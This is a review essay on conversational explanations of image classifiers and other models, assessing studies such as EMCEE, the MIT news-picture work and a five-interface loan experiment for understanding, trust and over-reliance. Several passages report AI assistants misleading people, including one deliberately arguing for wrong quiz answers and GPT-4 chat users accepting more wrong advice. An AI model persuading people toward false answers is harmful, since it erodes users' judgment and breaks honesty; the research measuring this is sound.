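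| Reading the picture | 16 | 4% | What the red and blue colours mean |

Most of the questions (68%) fell into the three largest categories, which cover background knowledge about machine learning and explanation methods in general. People used the conversation more to learn the basics than to ask about the classification of one photograph. Many first needed to know what a classifier was. Some did ask about the example in front of them, as with the leopard, which is closer to the theoretical case for dialogue, where a user asks why the label was not "Burmese".

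Zhang and colleagues often found the questions impossible to predict. They attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", experts' difficulty in imagining what it is like not to know their subject. Several participants thought a Grad-CAM heatmap showed actual heat. They believed the classifier recognised animals by their body temperature, and asked how it measured heat from a photograph or whether it needed a heat sensor. Others thought LIME was the classifier, or that the classifier used LIME to make predictions.

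The confusion about heat may help explain why people did so well with Grad-CAM before any conversation, even though they gave their own understanding modest ratings. The right answer was usually the heatmap that covered most of the animal and little of the background. Someone who took the bright colours for body heat would prefer the same heatmap, because they would expect the whole animal to be warmer than its surroundings. Choosing the right heatmap therefore doesn't show that a person understands what Grad-CAM computes.

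It also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that LIME and Grad-CAM explanations are fairly easy to understand, which they drew from the small number of questions about reading the picture. People who think that red means warm have little reason to ask what red means, so a low number of questions can also mean that people were confidently wrong about the picture.

A few participants raised the central problem, faithfulness, on their own. One noticed that the classifier and the explanation method were separate systems and asked how anyone could be sure that both followed the same logic. No expert can settle this from general knowledge. Questions that called for a new explanation, such as the one about fish and people, also require someone to run the classifier and the explanation method on another picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an automated explainer should be able to run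 both on new pictures, interpret diagrams and explain the basics of machine learning.

In the early version of the paper, they also compared the talkers' results by academic discipline and found no significant differences. They suggested that understanding AI takes specialised knowledge that none of the disciplines provides. The comparison is too small to support this, because only eight of the 60 talkers were in the engineering group and only two of those studied computer science.

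### What the rise in trust means

Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in LIME or Grad-CAM, not in the classifier, because earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether explanations increase trust in AI. Zhang suspected that many participants in those experiments had not understood the explanations. If so, a conversation that clears up the confusion should raise trust, and the most direct way to check is to ask about trust in the explanations.

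But the participants' confusion makes the answers hard to compare. A person who believed at the start that LIME was the classifier would have answered the first set of trust questions with the classifier in mind and, if the expert corrected the mistake, the second set with something else in mind. It is unknown how many people this affected, but at least two of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues quote had confused LIME with the classifier.

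Some of what the experts told people may also have raised trust without improving anyone's judgment. When participants asked what the methods were good for, the experts stressed how important explanations are in fields such as healthcare. They told one person that LIME was "particularly effective in complex domains", including healthcare, finance and the law. Zhang and colleagues think such answers help explain why people became more willing to use explanations. The participant had no way to check the claim about LIME and could accept it only on the expert's word.

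Trust rose by almost the same amount for both methods, even though people used one much more successfully than the other. After the conversation, the LIME group still got nearly half of the questions wrong. Their trust may still have been justified, because LIME may have described the networks faithfully in a form that people found hard to use. But if trust depended on how well people could use a method, it should have risen less for LIME.

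The experiment could not show whether the extra trust was deserved. The example on the page always had an explanation that made sense, and the test used photographs for which a better network had a better explanation. Participants never saw a method fail, so the experiment gave them no reason to trust it less. The rise in trust is therefore consistent with both expectations about dialogue, that it gives people better grounds for trust and that it simply persuades them.

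The experiment also included no wrong advice about the photographs, and it did not measure reliance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes trust AI models that make wrong decisions, and they leave it to future work to find out whether the trust in their study was misplaced. The evidence for their abstract's claim that conversations improve "collaboration" with explanations comes from the model-selection task. That task does not show that people who talk to an expert make better use of a classifier's advice.

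### Dialogue or information?

The participants who talked to the expert had everything the readers had, but they could also ask questions, got more information from the answers, and had something to do for 15 minutes. Any of these could have produced the difference between the groups. The experiment shows that a conversation with an expert is better than 15 minutes with a page of text, but not that dialogue is better than a good written explanation.

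Much of the extra information could have been given in writing, because most of the questions were general and the experts reused stored answers when a question came up again. Once the researchers had collected these questions and answers, they could have given them to the readers. Zhang and colleagues could object that nobody would have thought to write "a heatmap does not show heat" before hearing the questions, which is a good argument for talking to users before writing an explanation.

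An even closer comparison would give each reader the transcript of someone else's conversation. The reader and the talker would then see the same words, but only the talker would have chosen the questions. Work by Schober and Clark (1989), cited in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), gives some reason to expect the talker to do better. People who take part in a conversation build up a shared understanding together, while overhearers passively receive the result. A transcript might also answer questions that its reader does not have and skip the ones he does.

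Research on teaching has examined the same problem for longer. In earlier experiments, tutors were often free to cover things that the text left out, which made it hard to tell whether dialogue itself was better than reading, as many people assume. *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments with physics questions in which all the students covered the same content. Dialogue was reliably better, and by a large margin, when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue had no reliable advantage over text.

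The comparison with text depends on the kind of text. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a summary of this research, describes experiments in which four kinds of instruction produced similar results, but all four beat simply reading by about one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues' readers, who had one page and a timer, were much closer to the students who simply read. Almost any decent instruction, with or without dialogue, would probably show a large advantage over such a group.

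The physics findings also suggest why conversation itself might have helped. Most participants were beginners, and the material was probably too hard for some of them. One asked the expert to explain "perturbations of images" as if to a five-year-old. Dialogue helped physics students in that position, but the same research suggests a simpler remedy: rewriting the text for beginners. If the physics results carry over to image classifiers, a clear page explaining what LIME does and what a good explanation looks like might have closed much of the gap.

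More recent studies keep the content more similar across conditions, but they don't use images. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, offered the same explanation methods through a chat and a dashboard, but had only five participants. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people either a chatbot or written questions and answers to help them predict bike rentals, and found no difference in performance.

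## Conversations with an automated explainer

Human experts can't answer every user's questions about a classifier, so a practical system needs an automated explainer. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced EMCEE, a vision-language model trained to discuss heatmaps with beginners. They believe it was the first system to answer free-form questions about a static explanation. Earlier chatbots of this kind relied on templates and could handle only the questions their designers had foreseen. This was a serious limit because beginners ask unexpected questions, such as whether a heatmap shows body heat.

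EMCEE is a separate agent that talks about a classifier. Its input includes the photograph, the classifier's label, the explanation and a short description of the explanation method. It cannot run the classifier or the method on a new picture, so it answers from this input and from what it learned in training.

### Building EMCEE

Zhang and colleagues had very little to train on. The only suitable conversations were the 60 from their experiment with human experts, so they kept most of those for testing and had a model write its own training material. They started with LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, and went through this cycle five times:

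1. The model writes 2,000 conversations between a curious user and an assistant, 500 for each of four explanation methods (LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP).
2. A detector checks the assistant's answers and removes those it classes as false, together with the questions that led to them.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training, on the conversations that remain.
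4. The fine-tuned model writes the next 2,000 conversations, and the researchers set the old ones aside.

Models that train on their own output tend to become repetitive, because they overuse common phrases and then learn from them. Zhang and colleagues countered this with a repetition penalty. To choose each word (strictly, each word or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty changes this conversion for words that have already appeared in the current round:

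pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / (T + θgᵢ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (T + θgⱼ))

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i and zᵢ is its score. T is the "temperature", which controls how varied the text is, and θ is the size of the penalty. gᵢ is 1 if the word has already appeared and 0 if it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues set T to 1.2 and θ to 1.1. If two words both score 6, the one that hasn't appeared gets a weight of exp(6/1.2), or about 148, and the one that has appeared gets exp(6/2.3), or about 14. The new word is about 11 times as likely.

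The detector is a small text classifier. The researchers trained and tested it on 1,500 sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, half of them false. Students supplied 500 by copying true sentences from their class notes and then altering them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote the other 1,000, and experts checked them. The detector classified 79.5% of the held-out test sentences correctly.

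At that accuracy, the detector misses a fair number of false answers. Suppose 28 of every 100 generated answers are false, and the detector recognises true and false answers equally well. It would remove about 22 of the false answers, but also about 15 of the 72 true ones. About 6 of the remaining 63 answers, or 9%, would be false.

The detector also receives only the answer, not the photograph or the heatmap. It caught a generated reply claiming that Grad-CAM has no limitations, but it could not have caught a false statement about which part of a leopard a heatmap highlights. Fine-tuning did not help with this either, because it changed only the language part of LLaVA-1.5, not the part that processes images. EMCEE's training was therefore better suited to improving its general statements about explanation methods than its interpretation of individual images.

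Zhang and colleagues first compared EMCEE's replies with human experts' replies to the same questions. On two standard measures of shared wording, EMCEE's replies overlapped with the experts' about 80% more than LLaVA-1.5's did. Removing the detector reduced the overlap more than removing the repetition penalty or stopping after one cycle. The test with people was more important, because a reply can share most of its words with an expert's and still get the crucial one wrong.

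### The 60-person trial

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people with no background in explainable AI to three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another talked to LLaVA-1.5 without the extra training, and the third spent 15 minutes reading about the explanation. Within each group, five people worked with each of the four explanation methods. Everyone did the model-selection task and answered the 13 questions about their views before and after, as in the experiment with human experts.

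The LLaVA-1.5 group makes this design more informative than the earlier one. Participants in both chat groups could ask any question and had an activity to keep them occupied, so a difference between the groups should reflect the quality of the answers.

The table gives the average change in each group, on the same scales as before.

| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in selection accuracy** | | | |
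| LIME | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| SHAP | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| **Change in trust in the method** | | | |
| LIME | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.10 | +0.60 | +1.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| SHAP | +0.10 | +0.40 | +1.10 |

Each accuracy figure comes from five people answering five questions each, so a change of 0.04 is one answer. With Grad-CAM, the EMCEE group gained three correct answers and the LLaVA-1.5 group gained two. The figures for separate methods are too imprecise to interpret on their own.

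Combining the four methods gives 100 answers per group. The EMCEE group went from 46 right answers to 67, the LLaVA-1.5 group from 46 to 54, and the readers from 45 to 47. Differences this large between the groups' gains would be unlikely by chance (p = .007). EMCEE's gains with LIME and Grad-CAM were close to the 0.15 and 0.10 people gained from talking to a human expert, but five people per method is too few to call EMCEE and a human expert equally good.

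Participants who saw Integrated Gradients initially did worse than guessing. Across the three groups, they gave 16 right answers out of 75, when guessing would have produced about 25. They may have consistently misread the pictures. Darker pixels counted more towards the prediction, and a beginner could easily assume the opposite. After talking to EMCEE, participants got 11 of 25 right, still only a little better than guessing.

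Average trust in the explanation method rose by 0.88 points after EMCEE, 0.30 after LLaVA-1.5 and 0.03 after reading. Zhang and colleagues' significance test for this difference is unusable because its degrees of freedom do not fit a study of 60 people, but the averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. The groups began within 0.1 points of one another. The EMCEE group finished 0.9 points above the readers, with a margin of error of about 0.6, and 0.5 points above the LLaVA-1.5 group, with a margin of about 0.4. Willingness to use explanations rose by 0.85 after EMCEE and 0.28 after LLaVA-1.5, and fell by 0.18 after reading.

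With human experts, trust had risen equally for a method that people used well and one that they used badly. In this trial, EMCEE users' trust rose by 1.10 for Grad-CAM and SHAP, where their final accuracy was 92% and 80%, but by only 0.65 for LIME and Integrated Gradients, where it was 52% and 44%. People may have based their trust partly on how well they could use the method, but with so few participants the difference could also be due to chance.

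### Wrong answers and the feeling of understanding

Zhang and colleagues checked how often their automated explainers gave false answers. They sampled 30 answers from each model, split evenly among general questions about AI, questions about the explanation on the screen, and questions that went beyond that explanation. Three annotators judged whether each answer was factually correct. On average, they rated about 28% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 17% of EMCEE's as wrong.

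Zhang and colleagues credit the detector for the improvement, but the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. The models differed more in clarity when people asked about the explanation on the screen. The annotators found 83% of EMCEE's answers to such questions easy to understand, against 63% of LLaVA-1.5's. EMCEE's users may therefore have learned more because its answers were clearer, not only because more of them were true.

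Participants asked 358 questions in the 40 conversations, or about nine per conversation. If the sampled answers were typical, participants received two or three wrong answers in a conversation with LLaVA-1.5 and one or two in a conversation with EMCEE.

LLaVA-1.5's users nevertheless rated their own understanding higher, by 0.8 points on average, compared with a rise of 1.3 for EMCEE's users and a slight fall for the readers. Their gain in self-rated understanding was about 60% of the EMCEE group's, but their gain in accuracy was less than 40% of that group's (8 more right answers, compared with 21), so self-rated understanding is weak evidence of actual understanding.

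The comparison is limited because most of LLaVA-1.5's answers were right, so its users may have learned things that the model-selection task did not test. The researchers also did not check whether the people who received wrong answers were the ones who felt better informed. A stronger experiment would give some participants deliberately false answers and test whether their ratings rose just as much.

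Some errors would be hard for anyone to spot in a conversation. Of the 358 questions, 103 were about more than the explanation on the screen showed. One participant asked how the classifier would label an animal if its distinctive parts were hidden, and to see the explanation for that case. EMCEE could only guess, and such a guess can sound right even to an expert but be wrong about that classifier.

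### Newer explainers

LLaVA-1.5 is old by the standards of 2026. Current models contain far more knowledge about machine learning and would probably make fewer mistakes about LIME or Grad-CAM, perhaps without any special training. The error rates of 28% and 17% are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of an explainer built today. The trial also does not show whether better answers would make people's sense of understanding more accurate. If an explainer is nearly always right, its users have less reason to doubt the few answers that are wrong. Kruschel and colleagues warn that the fluency of language models could strengthen people's illusion of understanding.

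Newer explainers can also run explanation methods themselves, which EMCEE could not. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets the user's question, picks one of 11 functions, runs it and puts the result into words. One function returns the classifier's prediction, and others explain why the classifier did not give a different answer or show what would happen if the input changed. In a test with 71 questions about two prediction tasks, the system's replies matched the functions' output 93.6% of the time for one task and 91.5% for the other, even though the language model was fairly small.

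This reduces the risk that the explainer will make up a result, but the result can still mislead. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether replies were faithful to the output of the explanation method, and they stress that this measurement does not show whether the method is faithful to the classifier.

In a study with 30 people and a model that predicts diabetes, participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly with a new chatbot and 59.0% with an older one that used the same explanation methods. They also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with the new chatbot. However, participants could use the chatbot while answering, and the researchers had designed the questions so that it could supply the answers. The scores therefore mainly measure how easily people could get information out of each chatbot, not how much they understood afterwards or whether either chatbot was better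 than a static explanation.

Accurate answers may not be enough to correct a mistake someone has already made. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants often read things into an explanation that it did not contain. Seven, for example, assumed that a list of the smallest changes that would improve an applicant's score showed which factors had mattered most. They then talked to a chatbot that ran a suitable explanation method for each question, but their misreadings often persisted. One participant read a correct ranking of the factors and still believed that the list of changes showed their importance.

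The researchers concluded that the chatbot had answered the questions without telling people why their first reading was wrong. Their revised chatbot checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why, then shows an explanation that can.

Xuan and colleagues tested this chatbot in an online experiment with 316 people, who later answered ten questions about new applicants without its help. When the explanation was a chart of how much each factor had contributed to a score, people who had used the chatbot got 76.0% right, compared with 49.3% for those who had seen only the explanation and a brief note. When it was a set of curves showing how the score would change as one factor varied, the figures were 72.0% and 40.1%. People who had used a version that pointed out the limits of an explanation but offered no alternative got 61.5%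 right with the chart and 49.2% with the curves.

Greater caution could explain at most part of people's improvement. It would have helped on six of the ten questions, where the right answer was that the explanation did not contain the information, but people also did better on the four that the explanation could answer. With the chart, their accuracy on those four rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. The experiment had no group that used the ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that the revised one is better comes only from comparing it with the nine interviews.

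### Predicting what a model will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a model's output. Two studies of explanatory dialogue have used this test, though neither concerns image classification.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Working without help, participants first guessed the answers for a set of people. They then studied the model's predictions with explanations, and finally tried to predict the model's output for the original set. One group clicked on questions from a fixed list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would change the prediction, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group got all the same answers at once in a written report.

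The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107, of whom 53 had used the chat and 54 the report. The two groups predicted the model about equally well at the start, but the chat group did better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen chat user would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

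The chat gave people no information that the report lacked, and they saw only the answers they asked for. Its advantage must therefore have come from the format. Choosing a question may have made people think, or the report may have given them too much to read at once, in which case a shorter report might work as well as the chat. The experiment doesn't show whether free-form questions help, because nobody could type their own.

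The exclusions weaken the result somewhat. Mindlin and colleagues dropped nearly half of the people they recruited, including some who justified their final predictions with an attribute the model did not use. This removes inattentive participants, but it may also remove people whom the explanations confused. If one format confused more people than the other, dropping them would distort the comparison.

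The chat group understood the model better than the report group, but it did not rate its own understanding significantly higher and was no more confident in its final predictions. LLaVA-1.5's users, by contrast, had felt much better informed after a small gain in accuracy. People's ratings of their own understanding can therefore be too high or too low.

Chat may not always have an advantage over written answers. Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between their chatbot and written answers, perhaps partly because people made only modest use of either. Participants also had to identify where the model made its worst errors. They succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and the two groups again did not differ.

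The other study, *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested a chatbot that explains text classifiers. One classifier identified the purpose of a line of dialogue, another answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a third detected offensive tweets. Six people each tried to guess a classifier's output for nine texts. They saw explanations one at a time, in random order, until they felt ready to guess, which took about four turns on average. They guessed right between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation they had seen.

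The researchers conclude that people predict a model's behavior more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Their experiment can't establish this, because no group was limited to one explanation. Participants chose when to stop, and their wanting more explanations doesn't show that the explanations improved their predictions. Four of the six participants also co-wrote the paper.

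The high scores are less impressive than they look. The yes-or-no classifier was right 72% of the time and the tweet classifier 81%, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would have matched the classifiers' output at about those rates.

Feldhus and colleagues also noticed that explanations sometimes gave people false confidence. When participants rated an explanation based on an edited text as helpful, they guessed right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for all explanations of that type. These percentages may come from as few as five ratings, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

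The best results, nearly 95%, came with text explanations. A separate language model had written these to justify the classifier's label, so they could easily give the label away. For example, one explanation was that a tweet contained several insults about a person's body. Without learning anything about how the classifier works, anyone could guess from this that it had labelled the tweet offensive.

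## Whether people follow wrong advice after a conversation

Someone can correctly predict that a classifier will call a cat a Burmese without noticing that the cat is a Siamese. To test whether conversation helps people notice such errors, an experiment has to give them some wrong answers. Few such experiments use images, so much of the evidence comes from studies that use loan applications, bike rentals and quiz questions.

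### Guessing a hidden picture

In an early experiment that combined images, questions and wrong answers, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019, *Can You Explain That?*) had people play ExAG, a version of Twenty Questions. An early vision-language model picks one of several similar pictures, and the player tries to identify it by typing questions such as "How many people?" The model chooses each answer from a list of 3,000 and makes mistakes. The player can see all the pictures but doesn't know which one the answers describe, so she has to decide which answers to believe.

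ExAG shows players heatmaps and the model's answers to five related questions, which can help them decide whether to trust an answer. In one game, the model answered "toilet", and the most obvious toilet was in the fourth picture. The correct picture was the fifth, and the explanations suggested that the model might have mistaken a bathtub or sink in it for a toilet. A player who noticed this could find the correct picture by asking whether there was a sink.

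In the first version of the game, about 60 people in six teams competed for cash. Each game had 20 pictures, and players lost one point for each question and two more for an explanation. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations and 28% of the 49 in which they used none (p = 0.019). However, players chose when to use explanations, and they did so in 61% of the earlier half of the games and 91% of the later half, so the games with explanations tended to have more practised players.

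The second version was better controlled. Ray and colleagues recruited 69 online workers, who played 1,469 games with five pictures each. Most workers alternated between five games without explanations and five with them, while one group never saw any. Workers who saw explanations won 69.3% of their games with them and 64.3% without, a gain of five points. The researchers report a gain of 8.1 points (p = 0.0015) because they compare the 69.3% with everyone's first five games, including those of the group that never saw explanations. The five-point figure is fairer because it compares the same people. Most of the gain came from the answers to related questions. Workers who saw only those answers won 71.5% of games with them and 64.5% without, while heatmaps alone made little difference (66.7% with and 64.9% without).

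Even the smaller gain may not mean that players judged the answers better. In this version, they saw explanations for all five pictures, and the hidden picture's explanation tended to fit the model's answer best. A player could therefore win by choosing the best match without considering whether the answer was true.

In the most relevant games, most of the model's answers were wrong. Players won these games more often if they saw at least one explanation that independent raters judged correct than if they played without explanations (p = 0.013). Incorrect explanations lowered the win rate, perhaps because they made players doubt right answers. But the researchers sorted the games by explanation quality only after they were played. Good explanations tended to come with right answers (the correlation was 0.33 for heatmaps and 0.37 for related questions), so the games with a good explanation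 may have had more useful answers.

In ExAG, all players could ask follow-up questions, whether or not they received explanations. ExAG therefore tests what explanations add to a conversation, not whether having a conversation helps people resist wrong answers.

### Loan decisions with five interfaces

He and colleagues compared conversation with other ways of explaining an AI's advice, though their experiment was about loans. Their 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. For each applicant, they decided alone, saw the AI's prediction, and decided again. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI was right about seven of the applicants and wrong about three. In a pilot, 20 people without the AI's help were right about 60% of the time.

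Everyone got the same predictions, but with one of five interfaces:

- **No explanation:** participants saw only the prediction.
- **Dashboard:** participants could switch between five explanation methods. One was SHAP, and another let them change facts about the applicant and see the new prediction.
- **Scripted chat:** a chatbot offered the same five methods through buttons and menus.
- **Evaluative chat:** the scripted chatbot also referred to the three facts that had mattered most in the participant's own first decision, and encouraged the participant to compare them with the AI's explanations.
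- **GPT-4 chat:** participants typed whatever they liked, and the language model GPT-4 chose an explanation method, ran it and put the result into words.

The evaluative chat draws on Miller's proposal that an AI should offer evidence for and against a person's own view instead of defending a recommendation. Miller and his colleagues hoped it would make people think harder about the evidence on both sides.

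The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data, but only for the first four groups. They added the GPT-4 group later as a follow-up, so its results are more exploratory, and its participants may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
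|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Right advice in line with final answer | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice in line with final answer | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

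All four kinds of explanation made people worse at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who began with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if they saw only its prediction, and between 11% and 29% of the time if they also had explanations. This rate (RSR) was significantly lower with each kind of explanation than without.

The evidence that conversation itself does harm is much weaker. Neither the scripted chat nor the evaluative chat differed significantly from the dashboard in RSR. The GPT-4 chat did, by 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.13. The scripted chat differed by 0.06, with a margin of about 0.15, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

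Explanations may also have helped people accept right advice, but that evidence is weak too. RAIR differed significantly only between the scripted chat and no explanation, and the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059).

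The two rows on right and wrong advice are calculated from average accuracy and agreement. Let R be how many of the seven right predictions match a person's final answers, and W how many of the three wrong predictions do. The agreement fraction is then (R + W) / 10. A final answer is right if it matches a right prediction or differs from a wrong one, so accuracy is (R + 3 − W) / 10. For the scripted chat, agreement of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.67 give R = 6.3 and W = 2.6, so final answers matched 90% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice.

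Without explanations, people's final answers matched the AI's correct predictions slightly more often than its wrong ones. With the dashboard or the evaluative chat, the two rates were about equal, and with GPT-4 people agreed with a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones. The explanations made people agree with the AI more, but there is no sign that they helped people tell which predictions were wrong. Accuracy changed little because following more wrong predictions offset most of the gain from following more correct ones.

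The damage from GPT-4 looks smaller in these figures than in the RSR. Its users ended up agreeing with an average of 2.8 of the three wrong predictions, compared with about 2.6 for dashboard users. RSR exaggerates such differences when there are few cases, and each participant had at most three that could count. The large standard deviations imply that most people scored either 0 or 1. But RSR also misses one kind of over-reliance. Someone who learned the AI's criteria from earlier explanations might make the same mistake as the AI before seeing its prediction, and RSR would then leave that applicant out.

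The finding about over-reliance also depends on only three applicants. If the explanations for those three were unusually convincing, other applicants might have produced a different result, however many people took part.

### Why GPT-4's users gave in

He et al. suggest that exploring several explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, in which they thought they understood the AI better than they did and so overestimated it. They also suggest that GPT-4's fluent answers strengthened the illusion.

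Some of their data fit this account. People who felt more strongly that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts had lower RSR (correlation of −0.29), as did people who found the explanations more useful (−0.30). People who had used GPT-4 also did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the test of whether they gave weight to the same facts as the AI.

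But He and colleagues didn't measure whether people overestimated their own understanding. They could have asked participants to explain how the AI reached a prediction, then checked whether they rated their understanding lower afterward.

A general tendency to trust automated systems could also explain the correlations more simply. After the task, participants answered questions about how inclined they were to trust such systems. The more trusting ones rated their understanding higher (a correlation of 0.34) and had lower RSR (−0.19). Trusting people may rate the explanations highly and accept the wrong advice without the high ratings causing the acceptance.

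The account also can't easily explain why GPT-4 did worse than the dashboard, since there is no good evidence that GPT-4's users felt they understood more. He and colleagues predicted that conversation would improve understanding, but found no significant differences in self-rated understanding between the dashboard, the scripted chat and the evaluative chat. Their abstract nevertheless says that the conversational interface can bring about "a better understanding of the AI system".

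The abstract also says that conversation led to higher trust, which is only slightly closer to the results. Only one of the three trust scores differed significantly between groups. It measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, and the difference was between having explanations and having none. People who used a chat did not trust the AI significantly more than people who used the dashboard. GPT-4's users gave somewhat lower trust ratings than the other three groups with explanations, though this could be due to chance. They also accepted more wrong advice than any other group, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

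Other factors may also explain GPT-4's result. Some participants asked it directly for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated a wrong prediction from the AI, they would have heard the same wrong advice twice, seemingly from two advisers. Its users also saw a different mix of explanations. They looked at charts of how a fact affects predictions in general about four times each, compared with about 14 times in the scripted and evaluative chats, and more often used methods that explain a single prediction. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on a task the researchers had expected to take 30, so some may have agreed with the AI because they were tired.

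GPT-4 may also have given people persuasive arguments. Jones and colleagues provide better evidence for this, since they randomly assigned 420 students to discuss quiz questions with an AI assistant or to see only a one-line hint giving its answer. The last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It changed the student's mind 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a hint. But since the hint gave no reasons, a written argument might have worked as well as a conversation.

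The evaluative chat, which was meant to protect people from being persuaded, didn't significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. This is a weak test of Miller's idea, because the AI's prediction was already on the screen and the explanations still explained that prediction. The chatbot mentioned facts that the participant had relied on, but it didn't set out the case for the opposite decision.

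### Forecasting bike rentals

People do not always follow a faulty model. In an experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, 42 people forecast how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, using the weather, season and time of day. They also saw forecasts from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. Some of its errors defied common sense, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

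Everyone saw charts of how each factor affected the model's forecasts. Half of the participants could get help with the charts from a chatbot that had access to the model, and half from written questions and answers. All of them practised on 16 cases, half of which the model forecast badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made forecasts for new cases without feedback or help, and earned more money for better forecasts.

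On the new cases, participants' forecasts were off by 99.3 bikes on average, compared with 120.6 for the model. Those who had used the chatbot were off by 100.7 and those who had used the written answers by 97.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger study to change this result much, but that is too confident, because the three-bike difference has a margin of error of about 13. The chatbot could have improved forecasts by 10 bikes or worsened them by 15, and either effect would be large compared with the participants' 21-bike advantage over the model.

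Participants could have beaten the model without recognising its errors. Always averaging the model's forecast with their own guess could have been enough, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The experiment also gives no rate of over-reliance to compare with the loan results, because participants chose a number instead of accepting or rejecting advice.

Still, the bike forecasters knew that the model was imperfect, saw it fail in half of the practice cases, and could use what they knew about cycling in the wind. The people judging loans had no comparable practice in which to see the AI fail, and few probably knew enough about lending to spot a mistake. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people adjusted to a bad assistant only when they learned the right answers. These differences may matter more than whether people got their explanations from a chatbot. Neither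 study tested this directly, though, because Kruschel and colleagues gave everyone feedback and had no group without help.

### Advice about images people can see

People can usually check advice about an image by looking at the image, which they can't do with advice about a loan application. Zhang and colleagues note that people can easily label everyday photographs without help, so a conversation is unlikely to convince them that an obvious cat is a dog. The risk of following wrong advice is greater when people aren't sure what an image shows, as with a rare bird or a shadow on a scan.

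The quiz experiments support this distinction between sure and unsure users. In two of them, the first conversations were mostly about questions that students felt sure of. The assistant changed students' minds in these conversations 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer, and still did so 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. On the questions that students were least sure of, arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive. People who know something about a subject can use that knowledge to test an argument.

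Experts can also follow wrong advice about an image they can see for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment involved no conversation, so it shows how strongly people can over-rely on suggestions about images even without a fluent explanation. The review describes it as plausible that generative models would make the problem worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

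In a direct test, people would label images alone and then see a classifier's labels, some of which are wrong. A random half would also discuss those labels with a vision-language model. Recent experiments with images each lack part of this design.

Two of these studies come from researchers at MIT who had people discuss news pictures with GPT-4o, a vision-language model. The earlier one, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), asked 80 people to judge whether pictures and their headlines were real or fake. After three rounds of conversation about each item, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 90%. When people judged new items without the AI, accuracy was back to 60%. They had evidently accepted the AI's judgments of particular pictures without learning how to judge others.

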